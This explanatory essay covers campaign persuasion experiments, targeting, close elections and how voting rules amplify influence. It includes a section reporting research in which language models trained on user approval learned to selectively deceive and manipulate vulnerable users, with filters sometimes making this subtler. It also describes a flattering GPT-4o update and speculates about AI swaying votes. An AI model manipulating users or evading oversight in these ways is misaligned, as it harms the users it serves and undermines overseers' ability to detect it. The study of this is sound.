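| 12,500 | 2 | 4 | 8.9 | 2.2 |
| 50,000 | 2 | 2 | 5.8 | 3.1 |

In the second row, targeting works, since each conversation yields about four times as many votes as one with a randomly chosen voter. But the campaign expects about 9 votes per 100 conversations and gets about 2. With a larger experiment, the campaign finds a better group and overestimates the effect less. Testing again on new voters removes the overestimate, because the errors in the second experiment didn't affect the choice of group. By the sample-size formula in the previous section, though, detecting an effect of 2.2 points would take about 8,000 people in each half, so the second experiment would have to be larger than the first.

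Kalla and Broockman's estimates for pure independents show how misleading results from small groups can be. They range from -31 to 51 points, and both extremes come from the same experiment in North Carolina. Taken literally, they mean that canvassers lost almost a third of the state's independents in the presidential race, but won half of them for a judge by leaving a leaflet on the same visits. The interval for the 51-point estimate extends to 107 points, which is impossible because a vote share can't change by more than 100.

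### Asking voters first

A campaign can avoid some of this guesswork if it knows in advance why a voter might change sides. In 2008, many Oregon voters who supported abortion rights wrongly believed that their Republican senator did too. Two abortion-rights organizations surveyed voters and randomly selected some of those who shared their position to receive three pieces of mail and a phone call about the senator's record. Rogers and Nickerson (2013), in *Can Inaccurate Beliefs About Incumbents be Changed?*, report that this corrected the beliefs of one-third of the misinformed participants, and that the correction lasted. Just after the election, 64.4 percent of the voters assigned to receive the messages said they had supported the Democratic challenger, Jeff Merkley, compared with 60.5 percent of the control group, a difference of 3.9 points (standard error 1.4).

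This is one of only two clearly positive results among the 29 general-election estimates, so it might stand out by chance. If none of the 29 programmes had any effect, there would still be about a one-in-seven chance of seeing at least one estimate this many standard errors from zero. That is a reason to expect a true effect somewhat below 3.9 points. Chance is still not the most likely explanation, particularly since the voters' beliefs changed as well as their votes. The result also fits the informational account of persuasion, because the campaign gave people new information about an issue on which they already had firm views.

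The survey also screened out opponents of abortion, who might have liked the senator better after reading the mail. But Rogers and Nickerson did not send the same mail to unscreened voters, so the experiment measures the effect of the whole programme, not how much the screening added. Kalla and Broockman doubt that many campaigns could copy the programme. Most voters do not answer surveys, and few incumbents disagree with so many of their own supporters on an issue so easy to understand.

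### Working America's second attempt

Working America used experiments to find out which voters would respond. In North Carolina, one of the leaflets its canvassers left behind attacked the Republican governor over a law that barred transgender people from using the bathrooms of the gender they identified with. The leaflet said the law had cost the state billions of dollars. After receiving it, Black voters seemed to move towards the Democratic candidate, and white voters seemed to move away. The organization had not expected this, and took many white voters off its list.

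In an article for *Good Authority*, an online political science publication, Kalla and Broockman estimate that such changes in targeting won Working America "many thousands of additional votes" that would have cost many millions of dollars to win by other means. In *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters*, they put the gain over targeting based on polls, experience and intuition at 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race in one state and 9.3 in a Senate race in another. These gains are very large for an autumn campaign, but the evidence for them is weaker than in the original experiments.

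After retargeting, Working America did not randomly choose whom to visit. Kalla and Broockman instead surveyed voters five times, from before the visits until just after the election, and used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = change in support among people canvassed − change in support among people not canvassed

This removes any fixed difference between the two groups, but it gives the right answer only if both would have changed by the same amount without the visits. They might not have, because people who answer the door in October may well be following the campaign differently from people who don't.

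The Ohio study began with 3,545 people. Canvassers tried to visit 11 percent of them and reached 41 percent of those, or about 160 people. In their journal article, Kalla and Broockman estimate that the visits raised Clinton's vote share by 2.75 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 5.2. The August experiment, before the retargeting, had found an effect of -0.03 points by election day. The difference is 2.78 points. If each switch counts as two votes, that makes 5.6 votes per 100 conversations, which is probably where the published figure comes from. The number of people who changed their minds would then be about 2.8 per 100 conversations, half the published figure.

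Kalla and Broockman also checked whether the people canvassed had differed from the others before the visits. They found no sign of this, but the standard errors of the checks were at least 0.13 standard deviations and the effect was only 0.055, so the checks could easily have missed a difference larger than the effect. They describe the Ohio result as small and urge caution about it.

That estimate was also the most favorable of four, which covered the presidential and Senate races in Ohio and North Carolina. The other three were indistinguishable from zero. The Senate estimate for North Carolina was 2.5 points, with an interval from -3.4 to 8.4, which gives little support to the figure of 9.3 votes. The average of all four was about 0.9 points, with a standard error of about 1. In the North Carolina governor's race, the organization dropped many of the voters who had reacted badly to the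 leaflet. The leaflet's estimated effect was 3.7 points with the old list and 3.5 points with the new one, but both figures are too uncertain to show whether the new list helped.

Targeting by experiment may well have worked for Working America, since it is sound in principle and the Ohio estimate suggests it helped. But nobody randomly assigned some canvassers to use the new list and others the old one, which would have measured the gain directly. The approach also depended on unusual resources. The organization could pay for a large experiment months ahead, visit one household and skip the next, and look up each voter's race, which many states do not record.

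### Two million people chosen by a model

Most campaigns choose their targets with models alone, as did Acronym, the left-leaning organization behind the digital campaign that Aggarwal and colleagues studied. No experiment had shown that the people it targeted were persuadable. Acronym started with all 31 million registered voters in five states and kept those with a modelled Trump support score between 30 and 70, a middling score for likelihood of voting, and a low score for attention to politics or, from July 2020, for having a college degree.

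The programme does answer a common complaint that field experiments test too little advertising. The pollster Mark Mellman had compared them to testing the health effects of a single potato chip. Acronym's targets received an average of 754 advertisement impressions each over eight months. *Errata for A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, which corrects five details of the study but none of its conclusions, gives the cost as $4.46 per person. The estimated effect on average turnout was -0.06 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.12.

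The 0.7-point difference in the previous section came from a 0.4-point rise in turnout among people with Trump scores between 30 and 40 and a 0.3-point fall among those between 60 and 70. With about half a million people in each group, that is roughly 2,100 more ballots from probable Biden voters and 1,500 fewer from probable Trump voters. At $4.46 per person, the campaign spent about $1,300 on these two groups for every ballot gained or prevented. The true cost would be lower if the ads also persuaded some people to vote differently. Some Trump leaners may have stayed home because the ads changed their opinion of him, or because they lost enthusiasm without changing their opinion.

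Even this result involved some choice among subgroups. The researchers had planned to compare people by party registration, age, race, gender and how close the state had been in 2016. Party registration was missing for 72 percent of the participants, so they added a comparison by Trump score. The difference between Biden and Trump leaners has a p-value of 0.036, which is weak evidence when it comes from one of several comparisons. The effect is plausible, but a campaign planning around it should expect a smaller one.

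### Tailoring the message

A campaign can also contact everyone and vary what it tells them. Whether this helps depends on how much people differ in which message works best on them. Suppose half the voters are young and half are old, and a campaign has two messages, with effects in percentage points:

| Message | Effect on young voters | Effect on old voters | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
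| A | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| The better one for each group | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |

Tailoring gains half a point over sending message A to everyone. If A were the better message for both groups, tailoring would gain nothing, even if A moved one group much more than the other. A fair test compares tailored messages with the best single message. Comparing them with a randomly chosen message would overstate the benefit of tailoring, because the campaign could get some of the same gain by dropping its worse messages. A campaign that uses noisy tests to pick the best message for each group will also overestimate the gain, just as it does when it picks the best group.

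In 2023, Ben Tappin and colleagues tested a set of policy advertisements on a survey sample, used machine learning to predict which would work best on which people, and compared the tailored choice with the best single advertisement and with a random one. Tailoring had a substantial advantage on one policy issue but no clear advantage on a second. Matching advertisements to one characteristic of each person worked as well as matching them to several.

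Language models can write a new message for each person, so a campaign no longer has to choose from a fixed set. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts tested such messages in 2024 and found little gain from customizing them. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, then compared tailoring with conversation. In May 2024 they recruited 1,862 Americans for a study on immigration and 1,819 for one on whether teachers' social and political views belong in the classroom. OpenAI's GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing position in one of four ways:

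- a single generic message
- a single message tailored to the person's characteristics and views, taken from earlier survey answers
- a six-turn conversation in which the model argued its case directly
- a six-turn "motivational interview", a counselling technique in which the model asked questions and let people find their own reasons to change

The first three methods performed about equally well, although Argyle and colleagues had expected each method to work better than the one before. Most effects on attitudes were between 2.5 and 4 percentage points, and people's willingness to vote for a candidate with the model's position moved by a similar amount. The motivational interview was often the weakest method, and on immigration it had no clear effect.

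The experiment could reliably detect differences of more than about 1.5 points between methods. That rules out the large gains many people expect from tailoring, but the experiment could have missed a gain of 1 point, which would still be 25 to 40 percent of the effect of a generic message. The tailoring also seems to have been mild. When the researchers had a model summarize the main argument in each message, the summaries looked much the same for all four methods. The researchers wanted this so they could isolate the effect of presentation, but it means GPT-4 mostly gave different people the same argument in different words. In Oregon, by contrast, the organizations had found a specific fact that mattered to the voters they contacted.

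Argyle and colleagues cite other studies in which customization by a language model did help, so the question is not settled. But the much larger 2025 study of 19 language models also found only a small benefit from personalization. For now, a persuader with one good argument probably loses little by giving it to everyone. This makes mass persuasion simpler, because it requires no personal data, but also easier for opponents to notice and answer, because they can read the same message.

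### Learning whom to manipulate

Campaigns target voters mainly to save effort, and an AI that already talks with everyone would save little by doing so. It could still have a reason to treat people differently if a tactic worked on a few of them and put off the rest. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that language models can learn to do this without anyone intending it. They trained models by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, and the reward was approval from simulated users, similar to a thumbs-up. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get it. When only 2 percent of users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to recognize and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

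This follows from the arithmetic of the reward. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and manipulation gains g in approval from each of them but loses l with anyone else. A model that manipulates everyone gains overall only if 0.02g is greater than 0.98l, so g would have to be more than 49 times as large as l. A model that can tell the users apart can manipulate only the vulnerable ones, and it gains whenever g is above zero. Training of this kind amounts to continuous targeting by experiment. The model tries something, the reward measures the response, and training shifts the behaviour towards the users with whom it worked. Because training can include a very large number of conversations, noise is much less of an obstacle than it is for a campaign with 625 people per group.

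This behaviour is also hard to catch. If 2 percent of users are vulnerable, someone who reads 50 random conversations has a 36 percent chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Williams and Carroll tried adding safety training and using other models to filter out bad responses. These measures helped in some settings, but in others they backfired and made the manipulation subtler.

The users in this experiment were simulated, and the models were trained to win approval rather than votes. A milder version of the problem has since appeared in a real product. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas, and withdrew it within days. The company later wrote that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Users noticed quickly because the flattery was so widespread; if the model had flattered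 only one user in 50, the rest would have had nothing to report.

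## How many votes must move to change a result

Whether a campaign wins over one person in 200 or one in ten, it changes the result only if it moves enough votes to overcome the gap between the candidates. In a two-way race, the number of voters who must switch is just over half the margin. Most margins are far too large for ordinary campaign contact to overturn, but in a few elections several hundred switches, or occasionally just one, would have been enough.

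### Some very close results

Americans choose a president through the Electoral College, which has 538 electors, and a candidate needs 270 to win. Almost every state gives all its electors to the candidate who wins the state. In each of the 2016, 2020 and 2024 elections, the winner would have lost his majority if three states had voted for his opponent. The table lists those states, along with Florida in 2000, Quebec's 1995 referendum on becoming a sovereign country, and three very close contests for Congress in November 2026.

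| Contest | Margin in votes | Margin in points | Switches needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Florida, president, 2000 | 537 | 0.009 | 269 |
| Michigan, president, 2016 | 10,704 | 0.22 | 5,353 |
| Pennsylvania, president, 2016 | 44,292 | 0.72 | 22,147 |
| Wisconsin, president, 2016 | 22,748 | 0.76 | 11,375 |
| Arizona, president, 2020 | 10,457 | 0.31 | 5,229 |
| Georgia, president, 2020 | 11,779 | 0.24 | 5,890 |
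| Wisconsin, president, 2020 | 20,682 | 0.63 | 10,342 |
| Michigan, president, 2024 | 80,103 | 1.4 | 40,052 |
| Pennsylvania, president, 2024 | 120,266 | 1.7 | 60,134 |
| Wisconsin, president, 2024 | 29,397 | 0.86 | 14,699 |
| Quebec, sovereignty referendum, 1995 | 54,288 | 1.2 | 27,145 |
| Mississippi, US Senate, 2026 | 5,611 | 0.58 | 2,806 |
| North Carolina 5th District, US House, 2026 | 330 | 0.1 | 166 |
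| Minnesota 1st District, US House, 2026 | 317 | 0.1 | 159 |

Florida decided the 2000 presidential election. *Federal Elections 2000*, the Federal Election Commission's official returns, lists 2,912,790 votes there for George W. Bush and 2,912,253 for Al Gore, a margin of 537. Gore would have won if 269 Bush voters had switched to him, because each switch would have closed the gap by two votes. Someone who moved to him from a third party, or who voted only because his campaign asked, would have closed it by one, so he would have needed 538 such people. Ralph Nader, the Green candidate, had 97,488 votes in Florida, and about one in 180 of his voters could have made Gore president by switching to him.

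Some of the 2026 figures may still change slightly. The Minnesota margin of 317 votes, from Nir and Singer (2026) in *Morning Digest*, is the result after a recount, and officials are due to certify it on December 8. In North Carolina, McMorris (2026), in *Virginia Foxx Concedes to Chuck Hubbard After Recount*, reports a lead of 330 votes, and Inquisitr's *Virginia Foxx concedes North Carolina House race to Chuck Hubbard* (2026) gives the same lead out of 287,000 votes. ABC News' *Democrat Chuck Hubbard wins recount in North Carolina US House race* (2026) reports a lead of fewer than 300, with 99 percent of the estimated vote counted. The Mississippi count, from Higham (2026) in *Closest Senate races in history as Scott Colom clinches victory*, dates from November 12, before certification.

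Some smaller contests were even closer. Political Wire's *Recounts Find Four Who Won by a Single Vote* (2026) quotes a Boston Globe report that four candidates for the New Hampshire House of Representatives won by one vote. The chamber has 400 members for a state of about 1.4 million people, so its districts are very small.

### The 43,000 votes of 2020

Joe Biden won Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin in 2020 by a combined 42,918 votes, which is why people often say that about 43,000 votes decided the election. But each voter who switches between the two candidates changes the margin by two votes, so 21,461 Biden voters could have reversed all three states by choosing Donald Trump.

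They would also have had to include 5,229 voters in Arizona, 5,890 in Georgia and 10,342 in Wisconsin. Extra switches in one state could not have made up for a shortfall in another. Winning all three states would have given Trump a tie, with 269 electors for each candidate. The House of Representatives would then have chosen the president, with one vote for each state's delegation. Republicans held a majority of the delegations, so Trump would probably have won there.

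The same correction applies to the other two elections. The three margins add up to 77,744 votes in 2016, but 38,875 switches would have been enough to change the result. In 2024 the margins add up to 229,766 votes, and 114,885 switches would have been enough.

These totals also rely on knowledge that nobody had during the campaign. Forecasters can usually name the states that might be close, but not which of them will matter or how many votes would have to move in each. Ballotpedia's *Presidential battleground states, 2024* reports that on the day before the election, the forecasting newsletter Sabato's Crystal Ball moved seven states out of its toss-up category. It rated Arizona, Georgia and North Carolina as leaning Republican and predicted that Kamala Harris would win Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, but Trump won all seven.

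Suppose Harris's campaign could have won over the same fraction of voters wherever it campaigned. Pennsylvania was the hardest of the three deciding states to win, and she needed 0.85 percent of its voters to switch. The total number of switches she needed depends on how much her campaign knew in advance.

| What the campaign does | Voters in those states | Switches it must win |
| --- | --- | --- |
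| Wins exactly enough in the three deciding states | 16 million | 114,885 |
| Wins 0.85% in all seven close states | 32 million | about 270,000 |
| Wins 0.85% in the whole country | 155 million | about 1.3 million |

The list of seven states, which everyone had, cuts the number of votes that must move by about four-fifths. Perfect foresight would have cut the remaining number by more than half. An influencer that already talked with voters across the country would benefit less from either kind of knowledge, because persuading the whole country might take it little more effort than persuading seven states.

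### The chance that one vote decides

Instead of counting votes afterwards, a forecaster can estimate beforehand how likely a single vote is to matter. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, did this for the 2008 presidential election, with state forecasts from the latest polls a week before the vote. They split the probability into two parts:

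P(your vote decides) = P(your state is necessary for an Electoral College win) × P(the vote in your state is tied, given that the state is necessary)

A voter in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire or Colorado had about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election. The average for American voters was 1 in 60 million. *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred* (Gelman, King and Boscardin, 1998) gave a fairly similar earlier estimate of about 1 in 10 million for a close national election such as 1992, with roughly a tenfold range among states. Gelman and his colleagues thought the exact number mattered little in itself but was useful for deciding where a campaign should spend its money.

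The probability of a tie depends on the number of voters, n, and on how much probability the forecast puts near an even split. Call that second quantity f(½), the density of the forecast at a vote share of one half. One vote is 1/n of the total, so

P(tie) ≈ f(½) / n

In a hypothetical state with 2 million voters, the forecast is a normal curve centred on an even split, with a standard deviation of 2 points. Its density at the centre is 1 / (0.02 × √(2π)), or about 20. The chance of a tie is that density divided by the number of voters, or about 1 in 100,000. If the state also has a 1 in 100 chance of being necessary to the national result, each of its voters has about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the presidency.

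This calculation needs a forecast, but a lower limit on the chance of a tie needs much less. *A new argument for estimating the probability* (Gelman, 2024) discusses a short proof by the philosopher Toby Ord that assumes only that the forecast has a single peak. One way to see why it works is to suppose that the underdog has probability p of winning and the peak lies on the favourite's side. The density then rises as the favourite's share goes from zero to one half, so its value at one half is at least the average over that range, which is p divided by ½, or 2p. The chance of a tie is about the density at one half divided by the number of votes, n, so it is at least about 2p/n. That is 1/n in an even race, and 1 in 5n if the underdog has a 10 percent chance.

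Ord's limit applies to elections with a single count, and it is useless when the result is certain. Gelman gives the example of California, where 15 to 20 million people vote in a presidential election and the chance of a tie is much less than 1 in 20 million.

### How often it happens

Mulligan and Hunter (2001), in *The Empirical Frequency of a Pivotal Vote*, checked how often real elections are tied or decided by one vote. Of 16,577 contested elections to the US House of Representatives from 1898 to 1992, only one was decided by one vote, a 1910 race in New York that ended 20,685 to 20,684. Of 40,036 contested state legislative elections from 1968 to 1989, two were tied and seven were decided by one vote.

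They then looked up newspaper reports of these ten elections and found that only five had been that close. In the New York race, officials had made an arithmetic error, and the winner later reported five more votes for himself. In a 1978 race for the North Dakota Senate, a further recount turned a one-vote victory into a six-vote defeat. Mulligan and Hunter did not check the other 56,603 elections, so a few of those may have been closer than the records suggest.

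A very close result depends partly on the people who count the votes. In New Hampshire's 1974 Senate race, according to Higham, the Republican Louis Wyman first led by 355 votes. A recount put the Democrat John Durkin ahead by 10, and another put Wyman ahead by two. After a Senate panel spent weeks examining ballots, the state held a new election, which Durkin won by 27,000 votes. In 2026, officials in Ohio found uncounted ballots that reversed the result of a state legislative race (Skinner, 2026, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*). But recounts often change very little. The one in Minnesota's 1st District reduced a lead of 324 votes to 317.

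Small shifts can still matter when the count is imprecise, because recount laws also depend on the margin. In 26 states and Washington, D.C., a close enough result triggers an automatic recount, according to *How Do Election Recounts Work* (Greene, 2026). Mulligan and Hunter point out that one vote can matter by triggering a recount that changes the winner.

In their data, the frequency of one-vote results falls roughly in proportion to the number of voters, as the formula predicts, except among the smallest House elections. In state elections with about 20,000 voters, around one in 6,000 ended in a tie or a one-vote margin, which implies an f(½) of about 2. In the invented state above it was 20, because a good forecast showed the race to be even. A vote in such a race is about ten times as likely to matter as a vote in a randomly chosen contested race of the same size.

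### What a small shift adds to the chance of winning

The same density gives the value of moving many votes. If one switch has a probability of f(½)/n of changing the winner, a few thousand switches have a few thousand times that probability, as long as they remain a small part of the forecast's uncertainty. Write s for the shift as a share of all votes and σ for the forecast error, meaning the standard deviation of the difference between a candidate's forecast share and actual share. In an even race with normally distributed errors,

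gain in the chance of winning ≈ s / (σ√(2π))

Kalla and Broockman found that late contact in general elections had an average effect of 0.13 points. With a forecast error of 2 points, that raises a candidate's chance of winning by 0.13 / (2 × 2.507) = 0.026, from 50 percent to about 52.6 percent.

The forecast error of 2 points is assumed for this example. It corresponds to an error of 4 points in the gap between two candidates, because what one gains the other loses. If the forecast error is 1 point, the gain in the chance of winning doubles to 5.2 percentage points, and if it is 4 points, the gain halves to 1.3. The uncertainty about the effect matters more. Kalla and Broockman's interval runs from -0.29 to 0.55 points, so the change in the chance of winning could be anything from a loss of about 6 percentage points to a gain of about 11.

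For larger shifts and uneven races, the exact version is

gain = Φ((m + s) / σ) − Φ(m / σ)

Here m is the candidate's expected share minus 50 percent, and Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity is below its average plus z standard deviations. The table applies the formula to 0.13 points and to 3.23 points, Kalla and Broockman's average for ballot measures, again with a forecast error of 2 points.

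| Expected share | Chance of winning without the shift | Gain from 0.13 points | Gain from 3.23 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 2.6 | 45 |
| 48% | 16% | 1.6 | 57 |
| 46% | 2% | 0.4 | 33 |
| 44% | 0.1% | 0.03 | 8 |

A shift of 0.13 points helps a candidate slightly in an even race and hardly at all if they expect to lose by 8 points. A shift of 3.23 points would nearly guarantee victory in an even race and make a candidate who expects 48 percent of the vote the clear favourite. A persuader as effective as an ordinary ballot-measure campaign could therefore change the outcome of many contests that look fairly safe, if nobody campaigned for the other side.

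But the forecast error would probably be much larger in a vote on what an AI should aim at, because forecasters would have no earlier votes of the same kind to learn from. With an error of 10 points, a shift of 3.23 points in an even race adds only about 13 percentage points to the chance of winning. The persuader moves as many people as before, but more of the possible results are too lopsided for them to change.

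A campaign that picked its races at random would gain even less. With Mulligan and Hunter's density of 2, a shift of 0.13 points changes the winner in about one in 385 contested state legislative races, and a shift of 3.23 points changes it in about one in 15.

### Georgia with hindsight

In hindsight, it is easy to find an election that a tiny effect would have reversed. Ballotpedia's *Presidential election in Georgia, 2020* lists 2,473,633 votes for Biden and 2,461,854 for Trump, out of 4,997,716, which is a margin of 11,779. If 0.13 percent of all those voters, or 6,497 people, had switched from Biden to Trump, the margin would have moved by 12,994 votes and Trump would have won Georgia by 1,215.

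He would still have lost the presidency, because the same shift would have been too small in Arizona, where he needed 0.15 points, and in Wisconsin, where he needed 0.31. It would not have changed the result in most races. The median margin in the House elections Mulligan and Hunter studied was 22 points, so in a typical race 11 voters in every 100 would have had to switch.

The Georgia example also assumes a remarkably successful campaign. The estimate of 0.13 points mostly describes voters who received the contact. To win 5,890 switches at that rate, Trump's campaign would have had to reach about 91 percent of the people who voted in the state. If it had reached 24 percent, the share of uncanvassed people in the 2016 survey who remembered a personal contact from any campaign, it would have won about 1,560 switches. The example also assumes that the effect lasted until people voted and that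 Biden's campaign didn't respond to the new effort.

### Knowing where a race is close

Choosing Georgia as the example after seeing the count is like choosing the group of voters that showed the largest effect in an experiment after seeing the results. A campaign has to choose where to work before it knows the result, and the margin in the last election can be a poor guide to the margin in the next.

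Minnesota's 1st District shows how poorly a previous result can predict a close race. Trump carried it by about 12 points in 2024, and its Republican representative, Brad Finstad, won re-election that year by nearly 17, according to Inquisitr's *Jake Johnson defeats Brad Finstad, giving Democrats 260 House seats, AP projects* (2026). Two years later he lost by 317 votes. A Democratic campaign that allocated its money by the previous result would have spent it elsewhere. In North Carolina's 5th District, Chuck Hubbard lost to Virginia Foxx in 2024 but later beat her, an 11-term incumbent, by 330 votes.

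The parties were late to notice the change in Minnesota. Inquisitr cites an NBC News report that Democrats increased their investment there in the race's final weeks. Late contact achieved little in the field experiments, so a small shift is hardest to produce by the time polls show where it would be most valuable.

Both sides can see when a race looks close. The Green Papers' *2026 Contests Where No Candidate Received a Majority* lists receipts in the Minnesota race of $3.5 million for the Democrat, Jake Johnson, and $2.8 million for Finstad. When both sides respond to the same polls, much of the extra effort may cancel out. An influencer with a better private forecast than its opponents could start work in a close race while the opponents were still spending money elsewhere.

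## How voting rules pass individual influence on to the outcome

How much a changed vote matters also depends on the rule that turns votes into a decision. To compare rules, mathematicians often use a model in which every voter tosses a coin. This makes it easy to see how a rule responds when someone controls a few voters, introduces random errors or pushes everybody slightly in one direction. Real voters behave differently, and some of the figures below shrink a great deal once the model allows for that.

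### One voter

*Designing Stable Elections* (Heilman, 2020) represents a voting rule as a function f(x₁, …, xₙ), where each vote xᵢ and the result are either +1 or -1. Majority rule returns the more common value, while a dictatorship returns x₁ regardless of the other votes. A voter's *influence* is the probability that changing their vote would change the result when everyone else's vote is decided by a fair coin toss.

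Some rules give voters very unequal influence. A resolution of the UN Security Council needs votes from all five permanent members and at least four of the other ten. For any one member, the other 14 can vote in 16,384 ways. A permanent member is pivotal in 848 of them, and a non-permanent member in 84.

Under majority rule with an odd number of voters, you are pivotal only if the others split evenly. With three voters, the other two disagree half the time, so your influence is 0.5. With five voters, 6 of the 16 ways the others can vote are even splits, so it is 0.375. In general,

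influence = (number of even splits) / 2ⁿ⁻¹ ≈ √(2 / (πn))

The approximation comes from Stirling's formula for large factorials, but a bell curve gives the same answer. A million coin tosses produce 500,000 heads on average, with a standard deviation of √n / 2, or 500. The chance of getting exactly 500,000 heads is the height of the curve at that point, 1 / (500 × √(2π)), or about 0.0008 (1 in 1,250). Under a dictatorship, the dictator has an influence of 1 and every other voter has an influence of 0.

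### Controlling a group

An influencer who controls 1,000 of a million voters wins far more often than you would expect from these small individual figures. The other 999,000 voters give the influencer's side 499,500 votes on average, and the controlled votes raise that average to 500,500. This is one standard deviation above half, so the influencer's side wins about 84 percent of the time. With 2,000 controlled voters, it wins about 98 percent of the time.

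About half of the 1,000 would have voted for that side anyway, so controlling them gains only about 500 votes. An influencer who could change 1,000 opposing votes after everyone had voted would gain all 1,000 and win about 98 percent of the time.

Ben-Or and Linial (1985), in *Collective Coin Flipping, Robust Voting Schemes and Minima of Banzhaf Values*, found several voting rules that are significantly more robust than majority voting when some participants are unfair. They noted that dictatorship is the most sensitive rule. In their best-known example, voters belong to small tribes, and the country goes to war if every member of at least one tribe votes for it. Mossel (2020), in *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation*, calculates that with 65,536 tribes of 16, or about a million voters, the country goes to war about 63 percent of the time. Each voter's influence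 is about 0.00001, roughly a seventieth of what it would be under majority rule.

A rule can give every individual very little influence and still let a tiny group force one of the two results. Under the tribes rule, the 16 members of any one tribe can start a war by themselves. Preventing a war for certain takes 65,536 people, one in every tribe, whom Cherniavsky and Rudra (2005) call "spies" in *More on the influence of variables on boolean functions*.

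Another of Ben-Or and Linial's rules resists coalitions pushing for either outcome. Voters form groups of three, and each group's majority counts as one vote in a group of three at the next level, and so on up to a single result. With n voters, a coalition needs around n^0.63 members to have much influence, compared with n^0.5 under majority rule. For a million voters, that is roughly 6,000 instead of 1,000.

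There is a limit to how far such designs can go. Call a rule balanced if both results are equally likely when everyone tosses coins. Kahn, Kalai and Linial, in *The Influence of Variables on Boolean Functions*, proved in 1988 that every balanced rule has a voter whose influence is at least a constant times log n / n. It follows that every balanced rule also has a comparatively small coalition that can almost settle the result. Friedgut (2026), in *Small Influential Coalitions in $[0,1]^n$ via the Junta Theorem*, explains the step from one voter to a coalition, for rules in which an extra vote for a result never hurts it:

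1. Find the most influential voter and fix that vote in favour of the result you want. The chance of that result rises by half the voter's influence.
2. Treat what remains as a new rule for the other voters, and find the most influential of them.
3. Repeat. After a number of steps proportional to n / log n, the result is nearly certain.

As a share of the electorate, this coalition shrinks slowly towards zero as n grows. The theorem's constant is not a practical estimate, so the theorem does not give a useful head count for a million voters. Under majority rule, at least, a coalition far smaller than the theorem's upper limit is enough. By contrast, Miklós Ajtai and Nathan Linial showed that some nearly balanced rules withstand every coalition up to a size proportional to n / (log n)², according to *A Resolution of Friedgut's Conjecture on Influential Coalitions* (Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani,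 2026).

People asked about an AI's aims might submit ratings or written answers instead of a yes or no. Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani proved that when the final decision is between two options, a comparatively small coalition can still force a result even if each person can send a message of any length. Friedgut then published a shorter proof that a smaller coalition is enough. ChatGPT-6 Astra found that proof after he suggested what tools to try. But with richer messages, the coalition may be able to force only one of the two results. For example, suppose each of n people picks a number from 0 to n - 1, and a proposal passes only if nobody picks 0. Anyone can block it by picking 0, but no small group can make it pass.

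These results assume that the influencer must choose a coalition before the others vote. Heilman shows that if the influencer can instead see all the votes and then change any fixed number of them, majority is the most resistant of all balanced rules. Whether one rule is more robust than another therefore depends on what the influencer can do.

### A slight push on everyone

Suppose voters are evenly torn, and an influencer who controls none of them makes each one 0.13 percentage points more likely to choose A. A single voter deciding alone then chooses A 50.13 percent of the time. In a majority vote of a million people, A's expected total is 501,300 votes, 2.6 standard deviations above half, so A wins about 99.5 percent of the time.

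The table shows the influencer's chance of getting the desired result under each rule. Under the tribes rule, that result is war.

| What the influencer does | One decider | Majority of a million | Tribes of 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 50% | 50% | 63.2% |
| Controls the best-placed voter | 100% | 50.04% | 63.2% |
| Controls the 16 best-placed voters | 100% | 50.6% | 100% |
| Controls the 1,000 best-placed voters | 100% | 84% | 100% |
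| Pushes everyone by 0.13 points | 50.13% | 99.5% | 64.7% |

For a very small push, the gain is the size of the push times the sum of all the voters' influences. That sum is 1 for a dictatorship and √(2n/π) for a majority vote among n voters, or about 800 for a million voters. It is also the average number of pivotal voters, as *The pivotal set of a Boolean function* (2024) explains. In a majority vote, usually nobody is pivotal, but when the margin is a single vote, half a million people are.

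According to *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012), majority has the largest sum of individual influences among rules in which an extra vote for a result never hurts it. Mossel shows that dictatorship has the smallest sum among balanced rules. Majority rule therefore protects well against someone who controls a single voter, but it responds more than any other rule to a very slight push on every voter.

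This responsiveness is also the main argument for majority voting, because a less responsive rule would make less use of the little that each voter knows. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet considered voters who each have a slightly better than even chance of recognizing the better option. If they judge independently, a majority of them is more likely to be right than any one of them, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. With a million voters who are each right 50.13 percent of the time, the majority is right about 99.5 percent of the time, by the same calculation as before. Mossel proves that no other rule does better when the two options are equally likely to be the right one and every voter is equally reliable.

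No fair rule can avoid amplification altogether. Mossel considers rules that treat all voters and both options alike, and in which extra support for an option never hurts it. Under any such rule with n voters, a push proportional to 1 / log n is enough to make the favoured result nearly certain. Majority rule needs only a push proportional to 1 / √n.

### Independent errors and shared ones

Random errors have much less effect than a push of the same size, because most of them cancel. Suppose each of a million votes has a 1 percent chance of being replaced by a coin toss. About 10,000 votes are replaced and 5,000 of them change, with nearly equal numbers going each way. The count typically shifts by only around 70 votes, while its standard deviation is 500. The winner changes only 4.5 percent of the time, according to *Noise Stability of Ranked Choice Voting* (2022). The push of 0.13 points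 changes only 1,300 votes, but all in the same direction.

As an electorate grows, voters' independent errors tend to cancel out and shrink as a percentage of the vote, but an error they share stays the same percentage. In a large enough electorate, even a tiny shared error can therefore decide the result.

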